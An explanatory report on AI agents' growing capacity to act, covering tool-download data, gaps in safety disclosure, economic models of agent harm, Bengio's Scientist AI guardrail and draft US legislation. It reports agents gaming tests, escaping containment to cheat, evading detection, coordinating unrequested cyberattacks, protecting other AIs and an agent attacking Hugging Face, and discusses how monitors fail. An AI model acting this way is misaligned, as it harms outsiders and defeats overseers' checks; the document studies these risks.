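Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Smithery, a directory of agent tools. The search found 73,338 possible servers, which are small programs that each offer agents one or more tools. Stein then removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, leaving 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

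Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read information, such as ticket listings. Reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring money. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 of the tools and agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time.

Perception tools (51 per cent of published tools) and reasoning tools (13 per cent) only read or analyse information. The other 36 per cent were action tools, which can also change things. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 per cent over the 16 months, and from 21 to 71 per cent among tools from registered companies.

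Tools that control a browser or a whole computer caused much of the rise. They are harder to govern than specialised tools, which let a company allow an agent to read a calendar but not to transfer cryptocurrency. An agent with a browser tool can do both, along with almost anything else a person can do online, so the company would have to judge each action in context, and a person can't review thousands of actions.

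Most action tools support work with moderate stakes, and software and other IT tools account for 90 per cent of server downloads. Finance is an exception. The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Agents also help build the tools that other agents use. The share of new servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 to 62 per cent over the same period.

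Published tools may not be used, and downloads are only a rough measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures. A company that sets up a new virtual machine for every job may download the same server a thousand times, while an agent can use a remotely hosted tool constantly without downloading anything.

Stein also counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has two tools that read and eight that act, one download adds eight uses of action tools, even if the agent only reads. A few popular browser servers can therefore shift the totals a lot. The rise from 27 to 65 per cent is good evidence that developers increasingly want agents that can act, but it doesn't show that 65 per cent of what agents do changes something. The data also leave out companies' private tools, which may include the most consequential ones.

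### Developers' replies and later disclosure

The Index has a similar gap, because a developer may have tested an agent thoroughly without publishing the results. The developer may share them only with customers, or withhold details that would help attackers. The researchers read English and Chinese documents, so they could also have missed information in other languages.

Staufer and colleagues gave developers a chance to fill the gaps, sending them draft entries on 12 December 2025 and asking for corrections by 11 January. Only 23 per cent responded, and the researchers received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. The deadline fell just after the Christmas holidays, which may explain some of the low response. Still, if the researchers had missed published test results, the developer needed only to send a link. The low response therefore makes it more likely that the public evidence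 really was missing, though it is weak evidence about private testing.

Whether an agent is untested or its test results are secret makes little difference to a buyer, who has no results to check either way. It matters more to a regulator, who might require developers to test the agent in the first case and publish the results in the second.

There is little sign that disclosure has improved since. Corrections to the same end-of-2025 survey raised the number of blank entries in the Index from 198 in the February announcement to 227 on the current website. The survey is difficult to compare with the 2024 edition because it covers different products and only nine fields are unchanged. Lead author Leon Staufer told reporters in February that agents had become much more autonomous, "but we don't see more information on the safety of these systems", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial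 safety info missing on AI agents* (2026).

Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers of the models underlying AI agents report capability scores, but few report results on responsible AI tests. Recorded AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, though wider use of AI and better reporting could both have contributed.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). These figures cover models of all kinds over almost six years, so they can't show whether disclosure about recent agents is improving. They are consistent with the Index, in which only one of the five agents from Chinese companies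 had a published safety framework.

Meta and OpenAI described safeguards for Muse and Dots when they launched them, but those descriptions don't show how often the safeguards work. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify. Companies do report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game those tests.

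## An economic model of harm from firms' agents

The lack of public safety information would matter less if companies had enough reason to keep their agents under control anyway. They have some reason, because they pay for the computing their agents waste and may lose customers whose work the agents spoil. They have less reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Economists call such harm an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in deciding to do it.

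In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, builds a mathematical model of harm from firms' AI agents. Pinter uses it to work out whether market prices would restrain such agents, and whether investors would build more AI capacity than is good for people. One example in the paper is the harm that an OpenAI agent did to another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, which Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*.

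### Firms and agents in the model

The model has many identical firms, each too small to affect wages or the overall level of risk. Each firm's agent divides the firm's AI capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task. The firm then hires workers and produces its output from their labour and the useful AI work.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | AI capacity that a firm has installed |
| a | Capacity the agent puts into useful work |
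| b | Capacity the agent diverts, so that A = a + b |
| X | Total diversion across all firms |
| q | Probability of a common loss, which hits every firm at once |
| ρ | Share of income that remains after a common loss |
| m | Share of income that firms expect to keep, equal to 1 − q + ρq |
| ψ | Weight of the unauthorised task in the agent's objective |

Diversion is similar to reward hacking. In Pinter's example, a coding agent spends computing power on passing performance tests without delivering the software its owner wanted. An honest attempt that fails doesn't count as diversion. The owner knows the agent's objective but can't directly control how it uses the capacity. Hadfield and Koh compare this difficulty to an incomplete contract. A developer can't specify a reward for every situation, just as the parties to a contract can't foresee everything that might happen.

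Pinter assumes that the agent maximises the sum of two terms:

m × profit + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

The first term is the profit that the firm expects to keep, and the second is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. Because of the logarithm, each extra unit of diversion adds less to the score than the one before, and b₀ sets how quickly this happens. The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would cost as much in expected profit as it adds to the score:

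m × γY/a = ψ/(b₀ + b)

Here Y is output, and γ is the percentage by which output rises when useful AI work increases by 1 per cent. If ψ is small enough, even the first unit of diversion would reduce the value of the agent's objective, so the agent diverts nothing. An agent with a flawed objective may therefore behave well as long as useful work serves that objective better than diversion does.

### How prices restrain diversion

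Suppose agents across the economy begin to divert more. Staff then have a smaller amount of useful AI work to build on, so firms want fewer workers at the current wage. Because the number of workers is fixed, the wage falls until firms hire them all again. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which reduces the agents' incentive to divert.

For example, if γ is 0.2 and useful AI work falls by half, output and wages both fall by about 13 per cent, but the value of one more unit of useful AI work rises by 74 per cent. Most of this increase comes from scarcity, since the rise would still be 59 per cent if wages were fixed and labour received 40 per cent of output.

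This restraint works only because the agent's objective includes the firm's profit. Pinter suggests that the objective might include profit because, for instance, the firm's revenue pays for the agent's computing. An agent that only maximised its test score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages. Even with the restraint, owners and workers earn less than they would without diversion.

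### How shared risk weakens the restraint

In the model, total diversion raises the probability of a common loss:

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

The parameter ξ sets how sensitive the risk is to diversion. One firm's agent might damage others' systems, or a fault might spread through software that many firms share.

A common loss reduces firms' income but not the agent's score. For example, a coding agent gets credit for passing a test today even if a later disaster wipes out the income from the software. When the probability of a loss rises, useful work becomes less rewarding relative to the unauthorised task, so agents divert more, which raises the probability further. If a loss reduced the score by the same proportion as income, this feedback would disappear, although diversion would still endanger other firms.

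Pinter measures the strength of the feedback by Γ, the amount of further diversion that one more unit of diversion causes by raising risk. If Γ is 0.5, an initial increase leads to further increases of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of its size, so the total increase is twice the initial one. If Γ is above 1, each increase is larger than the last until agents have diverted so much that the scarcity of useful work stops them.

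A single provider that directed agents at many firms could reduce or increase diversion. Its agents would consider the risk to all its clients, which discourages diversion, but also the lower wages those clients would pay, which encourages it. This doesn't apply to firms that merely use the same developer's model, unless their agents coordinate.

### Three outcomes from the same economy

The economy is in equilibrium when agents correctly expect the amount of diversion. There is only one equilibrium if the probability of loss is fixed. But if that probability depends on diversion, expectations can be self-fulfilling, and Pinter gives an example with three equilibria. The diversion levels in the table are Pinter's, and the other rows are calculated from the model's equations.

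| | Low diversion | Middle | High diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Probability of a common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Share of income firms expect to keep | 86% | 18% | 2% |
| Output before any loss, compared with no diversion | 99% | 92% | 66% |

Technology and objectives are the same in all three columns. When agents expect little diversion, firms can expect to keep most of their income, so useful work is worthwhile. When agents expect a lot of diversion, firms can expect to keep almost nothing. One more unit of useful work is then worth about five times as much, before losses to diversion, as in the low-diversion equilibrium, but this isn't enough to bring agents back to useful work. The middle equilibrium is unstable because a small change in expectations moves agents away from it.

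Pinter chose extreme numbers to get this result. A common loss in the example destroys 99 per cent of output, and ξ is high enough that diverting a tenth of all capacity creates a 39 per cent chance of such a loss. The model also doesn't describe how an economy would move from one equilibrium to another. The example therefore shows that a trap of this kind is possible but doesn't establish how likely one is.

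### When the model favours less investment

Pinter then lets owners choose how much AI capacity to install. An owner keeps adding capacity until the last unit costs as much as the dividends it will bring. Owners ignore how their choices affect wages and risk because each is too small to change either alone, but their combined expansion raises both. Firms compete for workers, which raises wages and makes useful AI work less profitable, so agents divert more. This makes a common loss more likely, which hurts everyone and encourages still more diversion.

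In an economy with one sector, some diversion and Γ below 1, all these effects make the market invest too much. A small coordinated cut in AI capacity would raise human welfare. In Pinter's illustration, firms install 1 unit of capacity when the best amount would be 0.86. At the market level, the last bit of capacity requires a sacrifice of 0.200 per unit in household wellbeing and gives society a benefit of only 0.141.

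The result depends heavily on the owners' lack of control. If they could prevent diversion altogether, the market would produce the right amount of capacity. It also depends on the order of decisions. If firms commit to hiring before their agents allocate capacity, the wage effect no longer causes overinvestment, and the shared risk is the only reason to cut capacity. If Γ is above 1, the conclusion reverses and a small increase in capacity raises welfare.

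The case for a general cut also weakens when there are two sectors. Suppose one makes software, the other makes devices, and the economy needs both. More AI capacity in devices makes software relatively scarce, which raises its price and gives software agents a stronger incentive to do useful work. In Pinter's example, software agents divert 61 per cent of their capacity and device agents 0.25 per cent. Expanding the device sector reduces total diversion and raises welfare, so a charge on AI capacity raises welfare when applied to software but lowers it when applied to devices. This exception for devices disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other.

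An equal charge on both sectors raised welfare in all 27 versions of the example that Pinter tried, but the gain was tiny. A charge of 10 per cent of the average marginal cost of installing capacity raised welfare by the equivalent of a 0.047 per cent increase in consumption, or about $24 a year for someone who spends $50,000.

Pinter had no data on how much capacity real agents divert, so the paper instead reports a survey of four language models, which gave twelve assessments of 10,000 hypothetical software firms over one year. Their central answers imply a single equilibrium, in which agents divert 1 to 7 per cent of capacity and the chance of a common loss is 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. The expected loss is at most about 0.24 per cent of income. Shared risk added no more than 0.13 percentage points to diversion. In two of 36 further scenarios, the chance of a common loss was much higher, at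 about 68 and 83 per cent.

These answers are guesses, and the low level of diversion comes mostly from one of them, so they give little reassurance. But they show that the high-diversion trap requires assumptions far more pessimistic than the language models' central ones. The claim that owners ignore the risk they create for others is the stronger part of the argument, because it holds even with only one equilibrium.

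### Checking becomes the scarce input

Owners in the basic model can't check their agents' work. When Pinter lets them pay for checks, such as hidden tests, more checking doesn't always raise welfare. If every firm checks more and keeps the same AI capacity, useful work expands and wages rise, which cancels part of the benefit. But welfare rises if firms shift a little spending from AI capacity to checking.

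Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the main limit on what agents can safely do. More computing power and data make it cheaper to automate a task, but checking the result takes time from people with experience. They write the cost of checking as:

wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long a mistake takes to show up. A programming error may appear in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to show. A company automates a task when an agent costs less than a worker, but it checks the agent's work only when that costs less than the company is willing to spend. Many tasks could therefore be cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and competition pushes companies to use agents for them anyway.

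If agents do an amount of work L and people check a share s of it, (1 − s)L goes unchecked. To estimate the harm, Catalini and colleagues multiply this by 1 − τ, where τ measures from 0 to 1 how closely the agents' behaviour matches what people want. They call the result a "Trojan Horse" externality, because faulty work can look sound until long after the company has used it.

Suppose a company's agents do 100 jobs a day and its staff can check 80, so the share checked, s, is 0.8 and 20 jobs go unchecked. The agents' output then grows tenfold to 1,000 jobs a day, while checking capacity only doubles to 160. Now s is 0.16 and 840 jobs go unchecked. If 5 per cent of jobs have a serious fault, and staff catch every fault in the work they check, the number of faulty jobs that get through rises from one a day to 42.

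To keep it at one a day, the company would have to reduce the fault rate to about 0.12 per cent or limit its agents to 180 jobs. Catalini and colleagues recommend a limit of this kind, to be raised only as checking and reliability improve. They also expect companies to check samples. If staff can identify the riskiest jobs and check those first, harm will grow much less than 42-fold.

Even a doubling of checking capacity may be optimistic, because people learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, which agents are taking over. In a simplified version of the model, experience is proportional in the long run to the time people spend working or practising. If that time halves, so does experience, and each check costs twice as much at the same wage. Catalini and colleagues cite a study that found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed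 to AI. This is evidence of fewer junior jobs, but any shortage of experienced checkers would appear only years later.

Experts also help automate their own work, because developers can train models on the experts' corrections. Catalini and colleagues suggest replacing some of the lost experience with simulated practice, much as pilots use flight simulators.

### Compulsory insurance and capital requirements

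A company saves money by not checking its agents' work, but other people bear part of the resulting damage. Catalini and colleagues want governments to make companies pay for that damage, through either compulsory liability insurance or capital requirements. Either rule would apply to commercial agents above a set level of autonomy, and the required cover or capital would depend on the scale of their use and the harm they could do.

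Insurance changes what checking is worth to the company. Suppose checks cost $100,000 a year and reduce the expected damage from $500,000 to $100,000. A company that bears only a tenth of the damage saves just $40,000 by checking, so it doesn't check. If it has to insure against all of the damage and the insurer charges according to risk, checking reduces its premium by about $400,000, well above the cost of the checks.

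Under a capital requirement, a company must fund itself with enough of its owners' money to absorb losses, as banks must do for risky loans. Suppose a regulator requires $10 million for unchecked work and $4 million for the same work with checks. If this money costs the company 8 per cent a year, checking saves it $480,000 a year. The capital also makes victims more likely to be paid, because a company without it might go bankrupt first.

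Both rules reward careful companies more directly than Pinter's charge on AI capacity, which costs a firm the same whether or not it checks its agents. But insurers and regulators would have to measure the risk. Catalini and colleagues accept this, and say governments must first require standard incident reports, auditable records of agents' actions, and common formats for disclosure. Staufer and colleagues found that little of this information is public today.

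Catalini and colleagues also concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the system-wide effects of very advanced AI. An insurer relies on its customers not all making claims at once. If 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim in a year, their insurer can expect to pay about $10 million. If they all use the same model and fail together, it owes $1 billion. Pinter's common loss is this kind of simultaneous failure, so insurance is weakest against the harm that most justifies cutting investment. A limit on AI capacity doesn't depend on an insurer's ability to pay, but regulators would have to know which sectors to restrict.

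### Would buyers or cheaper checking solve the problem?

Neither paper estimates the size of the problem from data. Pinter's numbers come from language models, and Catalini and colleagues don't measure what share of agents' work people check or how fast that share is falling. They rely partly on analogies, such as the American property company Zillow's losses in 2021, when its pricing algorithm overvalued homes. Such cases show that automated decisions can hide risk, but not how often agents' decisions will.

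A business that pays by the token can switch AI providers as soon as an agent deletes its files. Pinter suggests that this freedom to switch could also discipline providers, although the model leaves out competition between them.

Catalini and colleagues reply that buyers often can't tell checked work from unchecked work, so they won't pay extra for checking, and careless sellers can undercut careful ones. Economists call this a lemons market, after the American term for a bad used car. Hadfield and Koh describe a more extreme version by Ely and Szentes, in which AI systems can copy themselves. If the market can't distinguish sound machines from ones that multiply too fast, the fast-multiplying machines take over production and human consumption falls to zero. Companies don't sell such agents today, but both markets fail because prices can't reflect quality that buyers can't see.

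Buyers can discipline sellers more effectively when an agent's failures harm the buyers themselves and show up quickly. A company that uses a customer-service agent soon hears from angry customers, and Catalini and colleagues count damage to reputation among the pressures that make firms spend more on checking. Buyers are less likely to notice a security flaw that stays hidden for years. They also have little reason to leave a supplier whose agents work well for them but overload other people's websites. Competition can therefore greatly improve agents for buyers without removing the externality.

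A stronger objection is that checking could become easier, which would remove the bottleneck itself. Catalini and colleagues partly agree. Some results, such as mathematical proofs, are easy to check however hard they were to produce. Better tools can also summarize an agent's actions for an expert, and tamper-evident records can show which model and data produced a result.

They are much more sceptical about using AI to check AI, because an agent and a checker with similar designs or training are likely to miss the same faults. Suppose agents do 1,000 jobs and 50 have faults. An independent AI checker that catches 90 per cent of faults would miss five. If the checker shares the agents' blind spots for half of the faults, it would miss those 25 and two or three of the rest, or about 28 in total. In both cases, the company's records would show every job as checked. The Center for AI Safety's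 overly lenient AI judge had a similar weakness.

Even so, the flawed AI checker lets fewer faults through than the staff in the earlier example, who checked 160 of 1,000 jobs and missed 42 faults. If the company used both, and staff chose their 160 jobs at random, about 23 faults would remain. But a company that sees a perfect checking record may dismiss the staff or give its agents riskier work. A checker built on an unrelated model would share fewer of the agents' blind spots, and Catalini and colleagues recommend independent checks for this reason. Most agents run on models from the same three developers, though, so companies have few unrelated models to choose from.

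## Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that do not act

An AI checker is less likely to share an agent's blind spots if its developer trained it differently. Yoshua Bengio, the University of Montreal computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Reports, wants to build a system called Scientist AI that could serve as such a checker. It would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true, but it would have no goals and take no actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a guard for agents and as a safer direction for AI development.

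### How training can produce goals nobody chose

The case against agents starts with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The developer may reward the wrong thing, a problem called goal misspecification. For example, an agent rewarded for making deadly diseases less common could get a perfect score by eliminating all life. A developer would think to forbid that, but Bengio and colleagues argue that nobody can list every unacceptable way of reaching a goal, much as lawmakers can't write laws without loopholes.

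An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is specified correctly, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, an agent in a video game earned a reward only for collecting a coin, which was normally at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. During training, going to the end had earned the same rewards as collecting the coin, so training had not favoured either goal.

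Pretraining on human writing is another possible source of unwanted goals, because that writing is full of self-interest and deception. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could explain why some models break safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though this doesn't serve any goal the user set.

Some subgoals are useful for almost any goal. An agent can't finish a task after someone switches it off, so staying on helps whether the task is booking flights or curing cancer. Controlling the computer that calculates its reward would also help, because the agent could then give itself the maximum reward. Bengio and colleagues worry that a sufficiently capable agent would hide such aims until people could no longer stop it.

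Some evidence for unwanted goals now comes from real incidents. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. These incidents are weaker evidence of a lasting drive for self-preservation, because an agent that cheats may only be pursuing a higher score on its task. The 2025 paper treats the likelihood of a catastrophe as unknown and applies the precautionary principle, under which developers should evaluate such a risk before taking it if the harm could be extreme.

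### The world model and the inference machine

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system can be a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but its only action would be to report probabilities, and its training would give it no reason to prefer one outcome in the world to another.

The system has two parts. The first, the world model, generates theories of cause and effect that could explain a set of observations, and weights each one:

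weight of a theory ∝ P(observations | theory) × 2^(−length in bits)

The first factor is how probable the observations are if the theory is true. The second factor favours simple theories by halving a theory's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down.

The second part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions according to their weights. Suppose a server crashes after a company installs a software patch. One theory is that the patch caused the crash, and the other is that an unrelated hardware fault did. If the patch theory is two bits longer but makes the error messages 12 times as probable, its weight is 12/4 = 3 times as large, so the two weights are 75 and 25 per cent. The company asks whether the patch would crash a second server. If the patch theory gives a 90 per cent chance and the hardware theory 2 per cent, the answer is 0.75 × 0.90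 + 0.25 × 0.02, or 68 per cent.

A model trained in the usual way can rely on just one of the theories and answer 90 or 2 per cent, because either may fit its training data well enough. Scientist AI's answers are supposed to be calibrated, meaning about 68 per cent of the statements it rates at 68 per cent turn out to be true.

No computer can go through every possible theory, so the inference machine would be a neural network that approximates the average across them. Bengio and colleagues compare the world model to the rules of Go, which fit on a page, and the inference machine to the large network needed to play the game well. Once the world model has a compact description of how something works, it can generate as many practice examples for the inference machine as the developer can afford. Bengio and colleagues expect this to reduce the need for real data, but they knew of no attempt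 to use such methods at the scale of the largest AI models.

### Keeping goals out of the system

Scientist AI would treat most sentences in its training data as evidence about the people who wrote them. If a thousand web pages recommend a dietary supplement, a language model learns to write similar recommendations. Scientist AI would record that a thousand authors recommended the supplement and separately estimate whether it works, since the authors might be selling it. The system could therefore learn from greedy or deceptive writing without learning to imitate it.

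The developer would train the system on a fixed collection of data and never reward a prediction for its effect on the world. Even a reward for long-term accuracy would be risky, since a system could increase its reward by making the world more predictable. Forecasts can also change what they predict, as when an election poll affects how people vote. Users could avoid this by asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. The system would keep no memory between questions, which would make a hidden plan hard to sustain.

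These restrictions still allow scientific work. Scientist AI could calculate which experiment would best distinguish between competing theories, and people would then carry it out.

### Checking an agent's actions

As a guardrail, Scientist AI would assess each action an agent proposes. It would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the chance that the action breaks the rule, and block the action if that chance is above a set threshold.

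For example, a company forbids its agent to delete customer data, and the agent proposes to copy old records to an archive and erase the originals. There is an 80 per cent chance that the rule means only that the agent mustn't destroy the only copy, in which case the risk of breaking it is about 1 per cent. There is a 20 per cent chance that the company wants the records to stay in the live database, in which case the action certainly breaks the rule. The overall risk is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1, or about 21 per cent, so a guardrail with a 5 per cent threshold blocks the action, whereas an agent that considered only the more likely interpretation would have gone ahead.

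A good guardrail could save much of the human checking time that Catalini and colleagues expect to run short. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, five of them harmful, and the guardrail blocks 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 2 per cent of the rest. Staff would review about 24 blocked actions a day instead of all 1,000, and one harmful action would get through every two days. *AI Safety* argues that a guardrail's predictions also need independent verification and operational controls around them. Without those controls, an agent could install a dangerous patch despite the guardrail's warning.

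The guardrail could share the agents' blind spots, depending on how it is built by LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI. The 2025 paper's short-term plan is to adapt an existing language model, which could bring many of the same blind spots. Only the long-term plan, to train a Scientist AI from scratch, would produce a substantially different guardrail.

### What LawZero has raised and published

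LawZero started in Montreal in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Hemmadi reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (2025) that a Gates Foundation grant had helped bring the total to over $35 million by August. By February 2026, LawZero was seeking money to grow to more than 200 staff, and Canada had signed a letter of intent to support it, according to Hemmadi's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (2026).

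On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to it. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) puts this at US$216 million, split between the two governments. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing capacity in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

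If the governments pay the full amount, LawZero will have raised about US$251 million. Cognition raised over $2 billion, about eight times as much, in a single round that same month. Investors will also fund research into alternatives to today's chatbots if they can own part of the result, but LawZero has no shares to sell. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that LeCun's company, which promises AI better able to navigate the real world, raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old.

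LawZero's total funding is also about half of the $500 million that the International AI Safety Report gives as the computing cost of one frontier training run. To train a system from scratch that can keep up with the best agents, LawZero would need a much cheaper method than the usual one. The new money makes LawZero depend heavily on two governments, although it chose to be a nonprofit partly to avoid government pressure.

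LawZero's researchers set out a formal safety argument in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider all the predictors that training might produce. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with a guardrail, would leave the risk of some serious harm above a set limit. They then prove that, under certain conditions:

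probability of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The inequality is simple algebra, so the case for safety depends on C and R being small. The paper argues that R is small because a major harm would require a predictor to underestimate the risk of one step after another in a harmful plan, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The paper argues that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is based on measurements of a working system.

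The paper also lists what the argument doesn't cover, including deliberate misuse, prompt injection, honest mistakes and agents built on top of the predictor. Prompt injection matters a lot for a guardrail, which has to judge actions that may come from hostile web pages. A predictor can also be honest and still miss a new kind of attack because its data contain too little evidence about it. The whole design depends on sorting raw text into facts and people's claims, but the paper gives only requirements for this step, not a finished algorithm.

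### Mitchell's case for keeping some control

A simpler way to reduce the risk is to let agents do less on their own. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) reviews agent products and research and concludes that the more control users give up, the greater the risk to people. It opposes fully autonomous agents, defined as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, and favors semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

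This argument applies even to agents without hidden goals or superhuman intelligence, because ordinary mistakes also do more harm when nobody has to approve an agent's actions. Companies could act on the argument now by restricting what their agents may do, whereas Scientist AI still needs years of research.

It is hard to decide which constraints are enough. Claude Code writes and runs its own code, but a user can confine it to one folder or make it ask before each command. Frequent approval requests take up staff time, and staff may begin to approve them without checking. Mitchell and colleagues accept that the balance of benefits and risks depends on the task and on how people are involved, so their rule excludes only the most autonomous systems.

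### Gwern's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that systems confined to prediction and advice ("Tool AIs") will lose to agents ("Agent AIs"). Gwern claims that tools will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable.

The economic part of the argument is that human approval is slow. If a system handles 1,000 requests an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, approving an hour of its work takes more than eight hours of staff time. A company that lets an agent act alone doesn't pay for that time, so it can undercut one that requires approval.

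The other part concerns learning. In Gwern's view, all problems are reinforcement-learning problems, because solving them well involves choices, such as which data to study next or how long to work on a question. A system can get better at these choices if it makes them and sees the results, but not if it only learns from the data it receives.

The development of recent models partly supports Gwern's view. Reinforcement learning produced much of their improvement, but so did pretraining, in which a model learns to predict from fixed data. A system can also make many useful choices without acting on the outside world. For example, Scientist AI could spend longer on a hard question or select an experiment for people to run.

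The economic part of the argument concerns only Scientist AI's commercial prospects. A slower product can be safer, and LawZero doesn't have to outsell Cognition to continue its research. The part about learning also concerns safety, because the 2025 paper says a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. If systems that don't act fall behind, agents will eventually propose actions that the guardrail can't recognise as harmful.

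### Turning an answer machine into an agent

A user could turn Scientist AI into an agent with a short program that repeatedly asks it what an agent should do next and carries out the answer. Chat models book flights through the same kind of loop. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose that a second copy of Scientist AI screen the questions and answers for danger. That could work while LawZero runs the system on its own computers, but anyone who obtained a copy could leave out the screening. The paper therefore also calls for laws and international treaties.

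Good advice could lead to the same result without any malicious user. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The most powerful resource may be the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. Removing goals from the training wouldn't prevent this, because the advice could be honest. A person would still have to accept the advice, but would be under pressure to do so if competitors already had.

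*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more broadly that training AI systems to be more effective makes them behave more like agents. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, so the example supports Bengio's diagnosis but is weak evidence about systems trained without rewards for results. If the claim also holds for systems trained only to predict, however, Scientist AI would lose its main safety advantage.

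All three objections are about safety, because each describes how a system without goals could end up acting dangerously. The same web page also makes the commercial point that AI companies build agents because their users want them.

### Managing risk where people use AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that safety requires a new kind of model. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because organisations needed time to adapt. They expect the same delay to give companies and governments time to find and fix problems.

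Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model can't be safe or unsafe by itself, since the harm depends on how people use it. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can check the sender's address and links. They therefore favour defences at the point of use, such as limited permissions, monitoring and better protection for likely targets. They also doubt that a badly misaligned agent would gain much power, because companies would first try it on less important work and see it fail.

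This view implies that the money would do more for safety if spent on those defences. But companies save money by doing fewer checks, and most developers in the AI Agent Index published no safety results that could help buyers decide which permissions to give an agent. Defences at the point of use also did not protect Hugging Face in July 2026, because the agent that attacked it belonged to OpenAI. Hugging Face could have relied only on its own security, which Narayanan and Kapoor would also want to strengthen.

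Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Bengio largely about whether a dangerous agent would fail early enough to warn people. An agent that misunderstands its goal probably would, but one that can tell a trial from real use might behave well until a company gives it more power. Some models can already tell the difference in laboratory tests. Still, a Scientist AI guardrail would itself be a defence at the point of use, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly a reason not to give up agents altogether.

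## Draft laws and other rules for agents

Companies have little financial reason to pay for defences that mainly protect outsiders unless the law holds them responsible for the damage. Congress has passed no such law for AI agents, but members had proposed three serious bills by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act as the strongest.

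All three bills would create a Commerce Department regulator to oversee testing of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties: the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. They released an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, the text of a discussion draft on 2 December. A discussion draft invites comments before the sponsors introduce a bill, so its wording may still change.

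### What the SAFE AI Act would require

The Act covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, so it would apply to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models run most commercial agents. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), developers' duties would include safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, with civil penalties for violations.

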